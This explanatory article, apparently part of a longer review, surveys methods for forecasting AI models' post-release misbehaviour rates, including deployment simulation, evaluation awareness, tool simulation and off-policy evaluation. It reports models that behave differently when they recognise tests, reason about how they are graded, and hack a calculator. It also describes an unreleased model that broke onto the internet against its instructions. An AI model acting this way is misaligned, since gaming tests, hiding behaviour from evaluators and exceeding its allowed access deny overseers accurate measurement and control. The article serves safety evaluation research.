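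Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. Rates often change little from one model to the next, so for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of about 1.5.

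The registered test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures, with higher probabilities scoring better. By this measure, the simulation did better than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. The simulation had a smaller error than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where the rate changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change.

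In six of nine categories, the simulation also forecast rates better than the difficult prompts did. The average advantage was barely statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers found and corrected a mistake in their calculation for the difficult prompts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count this result as confirmation.

### Finding misbehaviour that nobody was looking for

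Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have used the method to detect it in advance. This is encouraging, but it is a single example of a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new type of misbehaviour. They concluded that no new type occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the audit finds every type that appears at least ten times, but one past success doesn't establish that it does. A behaviour just below the limit could still occur about 28 times per million replies.

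### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the openings have changed, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to openings from its own conversations. The full error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / actual = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / actual).

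The first ratio compares the same model in the same simulator on two sets of openings, so it measures the effect of using off-policy openings. The second uses on-policy openings on both sides, so it measures the error from the simulated environment. Suppose the forecast is 30, the second simulation gives 20 and the actual rate is 40. The off-policy openings raise the forecast by a factor of 1.5 and the simulated environment halves it, so the two errors partly cancel and the forecast is only 25% too low.

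For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a mismatch between the software they used to generate replies and the software ChatGPT used, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulation but can't control what users will ask.

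The openings still matter, because the traffic changes even while one model is in use. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues drew openings from a long period, but now think using only the most recent ones might work better.

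A developer can measure the environment error before release by simulating the old model on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 from this check, with GPT-5.5 as the old model. But the check could miss a problem that arises only when the new model uses a tool differently.

Comparing two simulations also removes any error that affects both models equally. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the actual rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The simulated rates were too low for both models, but they correctly showed a large increase.

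OpenAI used such a comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase didn't materially change the model's overall risk. It tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so on average one in ten categories with no real change would appear to change.

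According to the same document, OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A developer can check a forecast only if it keeps the old measuring procedure and runs it again after release.

### When a model recognises a test

Everything so far assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. This assumption can fail if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.01% of tests. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.95% of real conversations, which is 95 times the rate in tests.

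More test runs would only measure the 0.01% more precisely. The policy is the same in testing and deployment, but its behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested, and almost all test situations contain those cues. In that sense, evaluation awareness causes a failure of coverage.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete conversation and asked whether the conversation came from a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, for statements that it was in an alignment test. Finally, they searched the chain of thought for any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model, which they call metagaming.

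| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The model classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

The traditional tests included maths problems, coding tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. Many were easy to recognise as tests because they looked like exam questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". The model classified 5.1% of conversations in simulated deployment as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates.

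This is strong evidence that real openings remove the most obvious cues. But in this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model began, and it might notice that the earlier replies aren't in its own style. The second and third measures can also miss a model that recognises a test without writing this down.

That may become a bigger problem. OpenAI says in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show. It also reports that monitorability, or how well a model's reasoning reveals what it is doing, has decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. Graders depend on that reasoning in several of the 20 categories. For example, they can't easily tell a deliberate falsehood from an honest mistake without evidence of what the model believed.

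### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat reply may need only the text of the conversation, but a coding agent may use hundreds of tools before it replies, reading files, running programs and sending requests to other computers. A simulation has to supply the results of these actions without letting the untested agent act on live systems, where it could do harm. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that hacked its way onto the internet to publish benchmark results it had been told to keep private.

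Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to generate the output that each tool would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. The simulator had four sources of information:

- the original run, so that it could return the same result if the new agent took the same action
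- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could actually run some commands
- a database of earlier tool requests and their results
- read-only access to network services

To check realism, another model compared a real run with a simulated run that had the same opening and judged which was real. When the simulation lacked the extra information, the model picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. When the simulation used all four sources, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

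Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own records also gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the error bars. GPT-5.5 was forecast to misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

An important weakness of the realism test is that GPT-5.4 both generated the tool results and tried to detect them. A more capable agent might detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The original run also helps least when the new agent acts very differently from the old one, which is when a new kind of harm is most likely.

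### Can outsiders check the forecasts?

The evidence for deployment simulation comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its researchers chose the categories, its models graded the replies, and nobody outside the company can repeat the main experiment without its private records. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the results but doesn't test them. The researchers did publish their failed hypothesis and correct an error that had favoured their method. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

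Comparing the forecasts with real traffic also doesn't show whether the grader is accurate. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate while the true rate is twice as high. An independent check would need people to grade a sample of the replies.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the method on public conversations. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 conversation openings from WildChat and had three newer models write the next reply. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent records. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared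 with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for the deception-related categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

WildChat is least useful for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) reported errors 37 times as large in six categories that involve using tools or completing long tasks. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, since most of those categories are among the six. A few extreme values may be responsible. WildChat is also a poor match for such work because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

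Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, which generates high-stakes scenarios. For those 11, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). A model's behaviour in ordinary conversations might therefore indicate how it behaves when the stakes are high. But as the researchers point out, both rankings might instead reflect common faults, such as poor refusals and factual errors.

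### Reusing human ratings of an older model

Deployment simulation relies on an automatic grader because having people grade hundreds of thousands of replies would be too expensive. A developer may already have human ratings of the old model's replies, but these don't apply directly to the new model.

Importance sampling could reweight them in principle, but its weights are as unstable for long answers as for long runs. If the mean square of each token's probability ratio is 1.05, the mean squared weight of a 500-token answer is about 39 billion. Many companies also don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate these ratios.

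Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, compare the meaning of the answers instead of their probabilities. An automatic judge scores the answers of both models. The method then uses the human ratings to correct the judge, much like doubly robust estimation:

V̂ = average judge score for the new answers + Σᵢ wᵢ (human ratingᵢ − judge scoreᵢ).

The sum is over the old answers, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. To choose the weights, the method represents each prompt and answer as a point in space, with texts of similar meaning close together. It then finds the weights that make the old answers resemble the new ones as closely as possible. The simplest version assigns each new answer's share of the weight to the nearest old answer. In practice, Xiang and colleagues spread that share over several nearby old answers, which is faster to compute.

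For example, suppose the judge overrates long answers by 0.2 and scores short ones correctly. Half of the old model's answers are long, compared with 80% of the new model's. If the judge gives the new model an average score of 0.70, the unweighted correction subtracts 0.10 and gives 0.60. The correction with the new weights subtracts 0.16 and gives the correct value, 0.54.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often people would prefer a model's answers to its rivals' answers. For GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human comparisons, its average error was 2.9 percentage points when the judge was a majority vote of small language models. A doubly robust estimator was off by 13.0 points and a correction without weights by 12.4.

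An error of three percentage points may be acceptable for a win rate near 50%, but not for a misbehaviour that occurs in 20 of 100,000 replies, where the error would be 150 times the true rate. The method also assumes that the judge makes similar errors on texts with similar meanings. "I searched the web and found nothing" has the same meaning whether or not the model searched, so the weights can't be used to tell a lie about tools from the truth.

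### Simulating a new agent from old runs

An agent's early actions affect what it sees later, so reweighting single answers isn't enough. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a world model on the old agent's runs and test the new agent inside it. The agent and the world model take turns, as in the robot tests described earlier, and another part of the model predicts the rewards.

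The world model uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a representation of the whole next observation, such as a web page. A model that writes the page token by token can make an early mistake that affects the rest of the page. Diffusion avoids this within a single page, but errors can still build up from one page to the next.

Liu and colleagues also steer the generated observations towards ones that suit the new agent's likely actions. This could distort the estimated values, because a real website's response depends on what an agent does and not on which agent does it. The steering did help with ranking on a simulated shopping site, where removing it lowered the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.30.

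They tested the method in six settings, using question answering, science tasks, household tasks and shopping. The rank correlation between its estimates and the agents' real performance averaged 0.82 and was never below 0.67. For importance sampling, the average correlation was −0.61, because the probability ratios for whole runs spanned up to 30 orders of magnitude.

These tests were easier than choosing between two good agents. In five of the six settings, the "policies" were one agent with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. The results are also uncertain because there were only five policies to rank, and in one household setting the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. Liu and colleagues measured how well the method ranked policies, so the results don't show whether it could establish that an agent meets a fixed safety limit.

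| Method | Data from the old model | What the new model does | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues) | Conversation openings | Writes the next reply | Rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour |
| OTROPE (Xiang and colleagues) | Answers with human ratings | Writes answers for an automatic judge | Win rates against other models |
| Diffusion world model (Liu and colleagues) | Complete runs with rewards | Acts inside the world model | Rankings of agents |

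### Rare failures, new tools and long runs

All three methods can miss a failure that is rare in the data. OpenAI says deployment simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky openings more often and then correcting for the oversampling, as in the methods for rare failures described earlier. They still recommend adversarial testing for the most serious risks.

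Even unlimited data from past conversations wouldn't cover a new tool. Suppose a company lets its chatbot send emails for the first time. The old conversations contain no requests to send one and no replies from people who received one. The company could add the tool to the simulation, but it would have to invent the situations in which people use it. Human ratings of old answers and a world model trained on old runs wouldn't cover the tool either. Williams and colleagues' forecasts worked reasonably well across successive versions of GPT-5, but they warn that this doesn't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

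An agent's behaviour over a long run is hard to forecast because the agent creates many of its own later situations. Deployment simulation tests one reply at a time, each from an opening that the old model helped to produce. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several replies in a row, but they were forecasting chat behaviour. An agent that works for days could make a small mistake on Monday, build on it on Tuesday and delete the wrong files on Wednesday. If the old agent never made that first mistake, its records contain no openings that follow from it, so the simulation would miss the deletion.
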